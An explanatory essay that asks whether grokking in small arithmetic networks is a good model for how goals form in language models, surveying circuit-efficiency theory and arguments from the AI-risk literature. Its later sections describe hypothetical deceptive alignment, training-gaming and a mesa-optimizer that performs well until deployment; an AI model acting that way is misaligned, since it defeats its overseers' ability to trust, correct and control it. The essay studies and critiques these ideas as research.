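# Is grokking a good model for how goals form in large language models?

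## What grokking is, and what a behavioral disposition is

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples early but fails on examples it has not seen, then begins to get the unseen ones right after much more training on the same data. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in 2022 in small networks that did arithmetic. Some writers on AI risk have since used it to describe how goals might form in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They suggest that a model whose habits look changeable for most of its training might settle into a fixed goal within a short stretch. Whether the comparison holds depends on what happens inside a grokking network and on how closely training a model's behavior resembles training it on arithmetic.

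A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, that together turn an input into a score for each possible answer. The loss measures how poorly those scores rate the right answer. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the loss on the training examples falls, and researchers keep other examples back (held-out or test data) to find out whether the network has learned anything beyond the ones it saw. Grokking usually involves one more ingredient, weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, write the quantity that training pushes down as

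average loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖

where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ for their overall size, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Between two sets of weights that fit the data equally well, the penalty favors the smaller.

### Filling in a table

According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI discovered grokking while trying to find out how many worked sums a language model needs before it can add any two numbers. Their models memorized the sums but failed on new ones. Then they accidentally left some of the runs going for days instead of hours.

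In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of roughly 400,000 weights on tables for simple operations. One table held division modulo 97 (keep only the remainder after dividing by 97, as a clock does with 12), and another held the composition of permutations of five objects. The network was trained on some of a table's cells and had to fill in the rest. The numbers appeared as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3. In the best-known run, which used half of the division table for training, accuracy on that half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

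The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network had 25 to 30% of the cells in the permutation table, removing another 1% lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. When it had a large share of a table, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within its budget of steps, even with 95% of the cells. Power and colleagues remark that the data might as well be random to a network that has only memorized it, as this one had.

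Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression, which doesn't use a neural network. Researchers still understand modular addition best, because they can describe what the network computes in that case.

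### One network, from start to finish

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small, one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture that language models use, to compute (a + b) mod 113. Since a and b each range from 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network trained on 30% of them. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch, a full pass through the data, was one update. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, with weight decay at λ = 1.

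The authors then took the finished network apart and found that it did addition by rotation. It had placed each number at an angle on a circle, added the two angles, and checked which answer lay at the angle that came out. The step that adds the angles rests on two identities from school trigonometry, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

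sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, the network combines these results once more:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine equals 1, its maximum, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c gets the highest score.

A smaller clock makes this easy to check by hand. Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2, and let k = 1, so that each unit is a turn of 72 degrees. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The number 4 sits at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give

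cosine of the sum: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sine of the sum: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

which is the point at 144 degrees, two units round the circle. Scoring the candidates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809, and 2 wins.

With 113 positions, the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers can be very small. At frequency 14, a wrong answer eight places from the right one scores 0.998 against a perfect 1. The network adds several waves together to separate them. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the sum of the two waves rules it out. Nanda and colleagues found five such key frequencies in their main network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Deleting any one of the five from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. This is unusually strong evidence for a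 claim about the inside of a neural network, which is why the example is so prominent in discussions of grokking. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports grokking with the same trigonometric identities, in a model that generates images of the answers. Some networks learn a different method, which Quanta Magazine (2024) describes as the "pizza" algorithm.

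The rotation machinery is a circuit, a set of the network's weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. Once the researchers knew which circuit to look for, they could measure how much of it existed at each point in training. They used two progress measures, continuous quantities that track a mechanism's growth before it shows in the network's behavior. Both rely on rewriting the network's scores as a sum of waves at all possible frequencies. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the Fourier circuit would perform on its own. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread across all frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them, but a network that has come to rely on the circuit should get much worse.

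Training fell into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The middle row is surprising because training and test loss stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network was getting more of its correct training answers from the Fourier circuit and fewer from memory. Someone watching only the losses might reasonably have stopped the run. The network still failed on new sums because the remaining memorized answers, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise, overwhelmed the circuit's output. Test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorized part, thousands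 of steps after the circuit began to grow. Weight decay favored the circuit because it does the same job with smaller weights.

The circuit grew unevenly, speeding up near the end. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, their earlier account of the same experiment, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) report that restricted loss (which they call trig loss) fell sharply between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000. Excluded loss rose smoothly from much earlier, which rules out the idea that the network wandered at random until it stumbled on the answer. Nanda and Lieberum could not have predicted when the jump would come, because they chose the key frequencies by inspecting a finished network, and they say they have no general threshold for predicting it. Across five random starts, memorization always finished at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

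The role of weight decay is also less clear-cut than this explanation suggests. Nanda and colleagues' network never generalized when trained without weight decay or any other regularization (any technique that discourages needless complexity). But the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run generalized without weight decay.

### Delay and abruptness

People use the word grokking for two things that tend to appear together. Miller and colleagues require only that a model reach good performance on held-out data long after reaching it on training data. *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, an article from Google Research, also requires that generalization seem to happen abruptly. An argument about goals can go wrong if it confuses the two meanings.

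*Delay* is the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing beyond it. *Abruptness* is how short a transition is relative to the length of training, whether or not a delay came before it. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the delay was about 8,000 epochs, and the cleanup in which test loss fell took 4,600, or about 12% of the 40,000-epoch run. The division run of Power and colleagues had a far longer delay, but it is less clear how abrupt the transition was. The rise in test accuracy looks sudden on a logarithmic axis, but it happened somewhere between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, so it may have taken up most of the run.

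Abrupt learning without a delay is easy to produce. When Nanda and Lieberum gave the network 95% of the addition table, training and test loss stayed close and then dropped sharply at the same time. Nanda and colleagues saw the same thing with five-digit addition. They gave the network new random sums at every step, so it had nothing to memorize and no gap opened between training and test loss, but the loss still fell in separate sudden drops as the network learned the digits of the answer. The delay came back when they made the network reuse the same 700 sums, so limited data produced the delay but not the abruptness.

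### Flattery has no answer table

Chatbots flatter users by praising a weak poem, or by abandoning a correct answer because the user objected. Flattering users and refusing harmful requests are both *dispositions*, which are tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations.

Such tendencies come from a different kind of training. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its developers then shape how it responds to people, and one common method uses comparisons. A rater, often a contractor, reads a prompt with two candidate replies and marks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies as the raters would. They then train the chatbot further to give replies that score well. Developers also write sample replies for the model to imitate, and they use other AI systems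 to grade replies against written principles. The model can learn to flatter without anyone asking for it if raters prefer the agreeable reply even a little more often than they should.

Suppose a user submits a mediocre poem and there are two possible replies, a warm one and one that points out two bad lines. A rater who values kindness would pick the first, a rater who values usefulness would pick the second, and the same rater might choose differently on another day. In addition modulo 113, every pair of numbers has one correct answer (47 and 92 give 26), but there is no agreed answer to which reply is better. Developers can hold back some comparisons and test the reward model on them, but raters disagree about those as well, so developers can't rely on a perfect score to show that the model has found the rule. Nanda and colleagues could also test their network on every pair it had not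 trained on, which is impossible for conversations because there is no complete list of situations to test.

The contrast is one of degree. Nearly all raters would presumably agree that a chatbot should refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent, and a developer can write that rule down. There is less agreement about flattery, candor, caution and most of the other traits that make up a model's character, and rules for them are harder to write.

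A disposition also need not be a goal. A *goal*, here, is a disposition to steer towards an outcome by different means in different situations. A model that merely flatters will praise everyone's poem, whereas a model with the goal of winning approval would praise the user who likes praise and be harsh with the user who prides himself on taking criticism. It might also cover up a mistake to avoid losing approval later. An observer who saw only how the two models responded to an ordinary user's poem could not tell them apart. This definition leaves open the disputed question of whether a goal also requires a single internal representation of the outcome in the weights.

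*Sudden consolidation* is the claim that loose dispositions turn into a stable, unified goal within a short stretch of training. If this happened to the flattering chatbot, praise, agreement and evasiveness would vary more or less independently across kinds of conversation in copies of the model saved before that stretch. In copies saved after it, all three would serve one outcome, even in situations unlike any in training. The change has to be abrupt, but it has to come after a delay only if one also claims that the model already fitted its training data well and looked finished.

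### Three differences

The comparison with grokking therefore extends a pattern seen in training on a table with known answers to training that has no such table. The two kinds of training differ in at least three ways, and each difference could in principle remove the delay, the abruptness, both or neither.

Behavioral training has label noise, meaning targets that vary or are wrong, so no rule predicts them perfectly. In modular addition, by contrast, every training example is correct and one rule predicts them all. A model could match its raters' recorded choices more closely by learning their individual quirks, without getting any closer to a general rule.

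Training can also have many near-equivalent solutions, which are learned rules that reach almost the same training loss but act differently on new inputs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesizes that in modular addition only two families of circuit matter for the loss, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Networks that start from different random weights settle on different key frequencies, but they fill in the addition table identically, so the choice of frequencies doesn't affect users. With flattery, the choice of rule does affect them, because "agree with the user", "be encouraging about creative work" and "say whatever this rater would reward" can all fit the same training comparisons but lead to different responses when a user proposes something dangerous. Nanda and Lieberum point to the most worrying pair of this kind, an aligned system and a deceptive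 one that gives exactly the answers an aligned one would. A researcher who expects training to reach low loss can't predict from that alone which of the two it will produce.

Finally, a behavioral disposition may not have a clean circuit. The addition network's performance depended entirely on ten directions in its internal activity, a sine and a cosine for each of five key frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the network's loss became worse than that of uniform guessing. They contrast this single circuit with the larger and more numerous ones that bigger models use on harder tasks. Even within modular arithmetic, Furuta and colleagues found no clear Fourier pattern for polynomials that don't factor. A broad disposition such as flattery might have a compact mechanism, or it might be the sum of many local habits learned from different parts of the training data.

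## The argument from grokking to suddenly formed goals

Writers who expect goals to form the way the addition circuit did seldom spell out every step of their argument. The version below combines several of their arguments and gives each step in its strongest form.

1. A general solution can be simpler than a store of cases. The store grows with every example it has to cover, while a rule costs the same however many examples follow it.
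2. Training eventually favors the simpler solution. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the pressure towards simplicity goes on working after the errors have gone.
3. The switch is fast. A general solution contributes little to behavior while it is imprecise, and takes over within a short stretch once it is precise enough.
4. An optimizer with a goal is a general solution of this kind. In a varied environment, an outcome plus a way of planning towards it takes less to specify than the right response to every situation.
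5. So a goal could come to control a model's behavior quickly and late in training, after the model already looked finished.

In this literature, an optimizer is a system that compares possible actions by how well they would bring about some outcome, and acts on the comparison. The experiments on modular addition support the first three premises, at least for one small network trained with weight decay. They are not evidence for or against the claim about optimizers, because a network that adds numbers doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome.

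### An optimizer that takes over piece by piece

The most direct statement of the argument is *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a post by the user orthonormal on the forum LessWrong. It appeared on December 6, 2022, less than four months after Nanda and Lieberum published the analysis that inspired it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The usual comparison is with natural selection, which optimized for reproduction and produced humans, who plan towards many other goals.

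Orthonormal begins with an AI that learns astronomy. Its trainers show it the night sky from planets in ten thousand star systems, one decade at a time, and it has to predict the next decade. They also reward it slightly for being simple. At first it memorizes the path of every planet. Then it learns a little trigonometry that reproduces those paths more simply, and later it learns Kepler's laws, which are even simpler and also work for star systems it has never seen. The example illustrates the first two premises well. However, every sky in it has a correct answer, a compact law underlies those answers, and the AI develops a better theory rather than a goal.

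Goals come in when orthonormal turns to reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever earned reward. Suppose the program has memorized an excellent policy, a specification of what to do in each situation. An optimizer could do equally well in some set of situations S. Orthonormal's condition for handing those situations over to it comes to this:

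complexity of the memorized policy on S > complexity of the optimizer + complexity of specifying S

As an invented example, say each stored response takes 1 unit, the optimizer takes 500, and the description of S takes 20. If S contains 400 situations, memory takes fewer units (400 against 520). If S contains 600, handing it over to the optimizer saves 80 units. A second group of 100 situations, which also takes 20 units to describe, would be too small to justify building an optimizer. But once the optimizer exists, handing over this group saves another 80. Orthonormal doesn't point out this consequence, though it is probably the best reason to think that a takeover would speed up once it had started. The argument's weak spot is that training has to build the 500-unit optimizer gradually, before it saves anything.

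Orthonormal argues that training selects the optimizer only for matching the best policy, so its preferences in other circumstances are arbitrary. If it is also much better than the machinery it replaced, it has spare capacity to pursue other goals. The post ends with a story in which an optimizer takes over one obscure subtask inside a large model, works out that training is selecting it by some criterion, and performs well by that criterion until the developers release the product and the selection stops.

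That falls well short of a whole model's dispositions suddenly consolidating. The inequality explains why an optimizer might spread, but only to situations where the same optimizer, with the same objective, does as well as the stored responses. A chatbot's responses to weak poems and to questions about nerve agents may not share an objective.

Nanda and Lieberum speculated that abrupt transitions are everywhere in large models, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small ones. Orthonormal concludes that stopping training early would be no protection, and considers an optimizer that forms before the model has overfitted its data especially dangerous. In that case the goal would form abruptly but without a delay, so the delay is no longer part of the conclusion. The speculation also makes the claim harder to check, since a smooth curve no longer counts against it.

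A commenter asked why test loss sometimes falls, rises and falls again (double descent) if such transitions happen all the time. The commenter suggested that memorized examples are all about equally hard to learn, whereas general patterns range from very easy to very hard, so models learn the easy patterns before memorizing and the hard ones after. If that is right, a goal would form late only if it were harder to learn than the individual training examples, and neither the post nor the comments give a reason to think it is.

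### The reply, and the speed of the switch

The most substantial criticism of the post is a comment by a user called LawrenceC, who doubts that the grokking experiments provide a mechanism for optimizers at all, because grokking set-ups differ materially from language model training. LawrenceC thinks the experiments hint at something more general about learning, namely that simple solutions that generalize often exist among a network's possible weight settings but work only once many components are in place. Weight decay and other pressures, some of them built into the training procedure, favor these solutions once there is enough data.

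LawrenceC doesn't list the differences between the set-ups, but one is that grokking experiments reuse limited data. The delay in five-digit addition depended on this reuse. A language model learning to predict text sees mostly new documents. The later stages of training are closer to the grokking set-up, because developers may train on a modest number of sample replies several times.

The reply does little to weaken the first two premises, and it explains the speed of the switch better than the post does. If the parts of a solution are nearly useless separately, behavior will hardly change until the last parts are in place. But this explanation gives no reason to expect a disposition to form suddenly if each of its parts helps on its own.

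The word "grokking" can mislead. Robert Kirk, a machine learning researcher, prefers "delayed generalisation" because it stresses the delay rather than the speed of the transition. Nanda and colleagues go further and deny that grokking is a sudden shift, since the circuit grows gradually. The premise that the switch is fast is therefore true of test accuracy but not of the circuit. If goals form the same way, tests of a model's behavior could miss a goal that was already growing, while someone who knew what to measure inside the model could track its growth.

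Lydia Nottingham describes a change of mind that depends on the same distinction. Nottingham had doubted that a model could acquire goals hostile to humans without some cause in its training or inputs, but then recalled how quickly language models develop induction heads, circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Such a transition can seem to come from nothing, even if researchers can trace its causes afterwards. Nottingham therefore expects more cases of apparently spontaneous change. The addition network supports the point that changes can appear spontaneous, but that point doesn't show that goals form this way. One reader began writing a comment to say that scheming was unlikely to arise quickly, but ended up unsure because researchers know little about how models generalize from reward.

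### Simple in what sense?

Evan Hubinger uses grokking as evidence about where training ends up, not how quickly it gets there. His talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* concerns models that behave well in training because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model acts exactly like a sincerely aligned one during training. Which of the two emerges therefore depends on the inductive biases of training, which are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

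Hubinger considers whether training has high or low path dependence. If it is high, chance events during training determine how the model turns out. He cites copies of the language model BERT that received further training on the same data and sometimes generalized in totally different ways. If path dependence is low, every run arrives at essentially the same simple solution. He argues that grokking supports this second view, because the network spends a very long time learning what looks like junk and still converges on the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible.

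If training does favor the simplest solution, Hubinger thinks deceptive models have an advantage. He divides a model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure, and an objective. Any capable model needs the first two, so models differ in complexity mainly because of their objectives. A sincere model has to contain everything its developers want, or at least a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive model needs only a simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out what the developers want when necessary. This extra reasoning makes it slower, which would be a disadvantage if training favored fast solutions, but Hubinger expects developers to stop favoring speed because doing so harms performance. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of the case, calls his claims somewhat speculative.

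Grokking is weaker evidence for convergence than Hubinger suggests. Networks trained on addition converge on the same outputs, but their differing key frequencies show that they compute them differently. When several rules fit the data but lead to different behavior, we can't assume that networks will converge even on the same outputs. The comparison of objectives also assumes that every candidate already has a planning procedure. Because it only compares optimizers with each other, it doesn't support the premise that optimizers are simpler than collections of habits.

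In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it is and how training selects for it. Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down, whereas weight decay penalizes the size of the weights. A planning procedure might take little code to write but still need large weights in a network that has to run it in a fixed number of steps. The argument from grokking needs "simple" to mean the same thing throughout, but the experiments on addition show that the general solution has an advantage only in terms of weights.

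In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo applies the idea directly to values. He describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, which he sums up as "grokking values". His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. An AI that values emotional connections with people and also values appearing trustworthy might systematize both into gaining influence over humans. Consolidation in the flattering chatbot would be another case.

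In Ngo's version, conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values, counteracts the push toward simplicity. The addition network has no counterpart to this. He suggests the small steps of training as one possible source of conservatism. Values can also become narrower. A model with a broad interest in resources might end up caring only about money if it is trained further where money is the only resource. He also questions how much simpler a model becomes overall when its values become simpler, because a single broad value may require more complicated strategies. He expects the shift from sincere to deceptive good behavior to be fairly continuous. So he accepts much of the case for unified goals without adopting the claim that they form suddenly, and he acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative.

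One commenter argues that people systematize their values when they do moral philosophy, which has little to do with a blind training algorithm. The commenter adds that an agent that cares about three things has no reason to rewrite itself to care about a fourth that summarizes them. Ngo replies that separate values are often too ill-defined to settle conflicts between them, so a capable mind would have a reason to revise them. If he is right, the model's own reasoning would cause it to consolidate its values, and experiments on networks that can't reason about their values would be a poor guide to when this happens.

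### Half-built goals, and goals that keep changing

David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that training would not produce the two properties a model needs to benefit from deception, a goal that reaches beyond the current stretch of training and an awareness that it is in training. Gradient descent makes whatever small change to the weights most improves performance on the current batch of examples. While a model learns to predict text, Wheaton argues, neither property improves performance without the other, so training pushes towards neither. By the time developers train the model to follow instructions, it already has the concepts it needs to understand what they want, and training can attach its motivation to those concepts before a rival goal forms. Wheaton's argument allows for consolidation, but he expects the goal that forms to be roughly the intended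 one.

Wheaton doesn't argue from grokking, but a later forum post, *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from it about half-built solutions. According to a footnote in the post, training pushed the weights mostly towards memorization and slightly towards the general solution to addition from the start. The circuit for the general solution built up in the same weights until it was precise enough to "snap into place". The post concludes that training might detect even very distant solutions, but acknowledges that nobody knows how general this is. Whether this answers Wheaton depends on whether a half-formed long-term goal improves training performance at all, as a half-formed addition circuit evidently did.

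The post uses grokking to argue that goals get replaced, whereas orthonormal uses it to explain how a goal first forms. A sufficiently capable AI that knows it is in training will seek high reward whatever its ultimate goals are, because otherwise training will change it. Its reward then depends on its abilities and not on its goals, so training no longer favors some goals over others. Even if the AI has fairly decent goals at this point, training will move towards a better agent with a different internal structure if one is possible. The new agent might reuse some of the old parts, but its goals will be stored elsewhere in the weights. Such shifts might happen many times on the way to superintelligence. The argument applies mainly to reinforcement learning on tasks that reward planning, and the author grants that a model trained only to predict text arguably faces no such pressure.

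On this view, abilities may appear suddenly, but no goal is settled until training can find no better agent. Grokking is weak evidence for the claim that training replaces one agent with a better one. The addition network discarded only memorized answers it no longer needed, which is quite different from discarding a working agent that already earns high reward.

One section title in the post denies that goals must "crystallize" once an AI can fake good behavior. The term belongs to a separate debate, where Carlsmith uses "crystallization hypothesis" for the claim that a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. Training-gaming means deliberately pursuing reward, in this case to protect the model's goals and gain power for them later. The reasoning treats the model as an engine with a slot for a goal. Because the goal in the slot already directs the engine at maximum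 reward, training can improve only the engine. Goal realists and reductionists disagree about whether networks contain anything like a goal slot.

Carlsmith is not convinced by the crystallization hypothesis. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain to reinforce whatever made him stack better than expected. If crystallization were true, the altruist would keep his values and become very good at stacking. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that he would come to love good stacking and feel revulsion at bad stacking, because the habits and tastes that make people skilled are hard to separate from what they care about. He finds it more defensible to claim that goals drift, but not far enough to undermine the strategy. He is unsure how large the drift would be.

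Katja Grace suggested another difficulty to Carlsmith. If many different goals would all lead a model to game its training, nothing keeps the model's current goal from changing. Training could turn a model that wants paperclips into one that wants staples without reducing its reward. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to game its training, and Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't do so.

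Sudden consolidation concerns how a goal forms, while crystallization concerns whether it lasts once the model has adopted a particular strategy. A goal could form slowly over the whole of training and then stop changing, or form suddenly and keep drifting. Grokking is a model only of how a goal forms. The addition circuit lasts because any departure from the correct addition table raises the loss, whereas Grace's paperclip model could change its goal without raising the loss.

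### Where the three differences strike

Label noise is a problem for the premise that training eventually favors the simpler solution, because memorizing the choices that a general rule gets wrong still lowers the loss. The pressure towards simplicity has to outweigh that gain. The premise can still hold, since a rule with a list of exceptions may be simpler than a complete list of cases. Label noise is a bigger problem for the delay than for the abruptness, because the delay begins only when the model has fitted its training data, and with noisy data that may happen very late or never.

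If several solutions are nearly equivalent, a model could still switch to one quickly, but finding a general solution wouldn't imply that it had settled on one particular goal. If "be encouraging" and "win approval" are about equally simple, a preference for simplicity doesn't determine which one the model learns. Different training runs might abruptly produce different rules, or a single run might move from one rule to another, as happens with Grace's paperclip model. This weakens the prediction of which goal will form, and the claim that it will be stable, more than the prediction that something will form suddenly.

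The lack of a compact mechanism would weaken the argument most, because it would cast doubt on both the premise that a general solution is simpler and the premise that an optimizer with a goal is such a solution. If flattery is a sum of local habits, training has no simpler solution to replace them with. LawrenceC's reason for expecting a fast switch would also no longer apply, since habits that each earn reward on their own can develop independently.

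## What the theory of grokking requires

The argument from grokking assumes that training favors the simpler of two solutions, and the theory of the addition experiments defines "simpler" exactly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, derives this preference from the quantity that training minimizes and uses it to predict when a network will generalize late, generalize only partly, or stop generalizing. The theory is mainly about the delay in generalization. Abrupt generalization can come from a different mechanism that involves no memorization, so changing the training conditions can remove the delay but leave the abruptness.

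### The cost of a memorized answer

A network gives each candidate answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, measured in nats. Training minimizes the average loss plus the weight-decay penalty.

The loss keeps falling after the network gets every training example right, because greater confidence in the right answers always lowers it. With two candidate answers, a logit of 5 in favor of the right one gives a loss of 0.0067 nats, and a logit of 10 gives 0.00005. But larger logits usually take larger weights, which raise the penalty, so training settles where increasing the logits further would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the loss.

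If the network contains two circuits that both get the training examples right, it can lower its total loss by relying more on the one that produces larger logits from weights of the same size. Varma and colleagues call this property efficiency. A circuit that really adds needs no change when the training set gains another sum, so its efficiency stays the same. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient because it has to store another answer, which takes larger weights for the same logits. Memorizing is probably more efficient with fewer than five examples, and adding with thousands. The two circuits are equally efficient at some size in between, called the critical dataset size. The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect this size, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

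In a simulation by Varma and colleagues, test loss fell later than training loss only when the general solution was both more efficient and slower to learn than memorization. The simulation used two fixed lookup tables, one that was right everywhere and one that was right only on the training examples, and training adjusted the weight given to each. When the general table was twice as efficient but slower to learn, test loss stayed high at first, and the table's weight began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. When the general table was the less efficient one, test loss never fell. When the weights of both tables grew at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

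### Taking data away

The theory makes predictions that nobody had tested, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Researchers measured the efficiency of memorization alone by training networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. They measured the efficiency of the general solution by using large training sets and checking that the Fourier algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the logits' size. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logit, while the generalizing networks did not. But efficiency varied considerably with the networks' random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

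The next prediction was *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned to add should go back to memorizing if its training continues on a set smaller than the critical size. Researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs of the addition table and then continued training on subsets, which ranged from 390 to 1,494 pairs in one set of runs. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the missing pairs fell from near perfect to near zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed perfect. The drop came at almost the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Removing examples was enough to make the networks lose the rule, even though nothing in the smaller set contradicted it. Other operations on numbers and permutations gave similar results.

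A goal that formed through grokking might not be permanent. According to this theory, a network keeps a general solution only while the training data make it more efficient than memorization. Further training on a small, narrow dataset could therefore replace the goal with memorized responses, an effect called ungrokking.

Near the critical size, the researchers looked for *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling accuracy. They trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 training sets of between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended in clear semi-grokking, and one example settled at 83% test accuracy. Others paused midway. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that it had learned a second, more efficient circuit for addition.

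The theory permits semi-grokking without requiring it. In the simplified model, strengthening a circuit by a factor w multiplies the size of its weights by w^(1/κ), where κ is a constant that depends on the network. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes over completely. If κ is below 2, all the circuits survive, with strengths proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

where P is the size of the weights that each circuit needs for the same logits. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a memorizing circuit that costs twice as much keeps an eighth of the general circuit's strength. The semi-grokking runs suggest that real networks can also end in a mixture.

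The critical dataset size is also less definite than its name suggests. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already learned to add kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. The accuracy a network ends up with on a given amount of data therefore depends partly on what it learned earlier, and the paper reporting these results calls the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

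In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Varma called one of the theory's simplifications "completely unrealistic". The theory treats the circuits as independent until their logits add up, but the circuits in a real network share many of the same weights. The theory mostly describes where training ends and explains little about how it gets there. Why the general circuit develops more slowly is still an open question. The theory also doesn't explain grokking without weight decay, though Varma and his co-authors think some other pressure towards simplicity could account for it.

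Two further limitations matter more for behavioral training. The sharp transition in the addition task depends on there being only two clusters of circuits, with none in between. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to have many families of circuits that contribute different things and differ in speed and efficiency. They also note that efficiency is less well defined when no circuit fits the training data perfectly. A circuit for flattery would not fit the data perfectly if raters disagreed about when flattery is welcome.

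### How long the wait lasts

Circuit efficiency predicts which solution wins but not when. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the wait:

delay ∝ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

Here V is the squared size of the weights, measured when the network has memorized its data (V_mem) and after it generalizes (V_post). γ is the fraction by which V shrinks at each step. The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at each step. In the theory for plain gradient descent, γ equals the learning rate (the size of each training step) times the strength of weight decay.

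The formula was tested on 293 training runs, most of them on modular addition. Within the range where grokking was reliable, the time to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). The same relation held somewhat less closely for the learning rate (R² = 0.92). Across seven sizes of addition table, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. Forecasts made with the formula soon after memorization were off by an average of 34.6% over 60 runs, and 57 of the 60 were too long.

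The constant in the formula is less well supported than the correlation. For addition modulo 97, V fell from 4,297 to 307, and the logarithm of that ratio is 2.64. The paper reports a predicted delay of 1,322 steps and a measured one of 950. That prediction matches γ = 0.002, the rate at which weight decay alone would shrink the squared size. But according to the paper, the prediction used the rate fitted to the runs, about 0.00145, which would give about 1,820 steps, almost twice the measured delay.

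The law also fails in places. When Truong and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time to generalize rose from 840 steps to 100,350, about 120 times as long rather than the 20 times the law predicts. At a weight decay of 2, three of ten networks generalized after more than 40,000 steps on average, although V was almost the same before and after (599 and 602). Under one of the paper's theorems, V must be larger before such a late transition than after it. Truong and colleagues limit their claims to training with weight decay, so the claims don't cover Power and colleagues' million-step run, which had none.

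Another experiment supports the idea that weight size matters. Truong and colleagues report that *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* fixed the size of a network's internal vectors, and that the network then learned addition without a memorization plateau, even with no weight decay. But the same constraint did not speed up learning to compose permutations.

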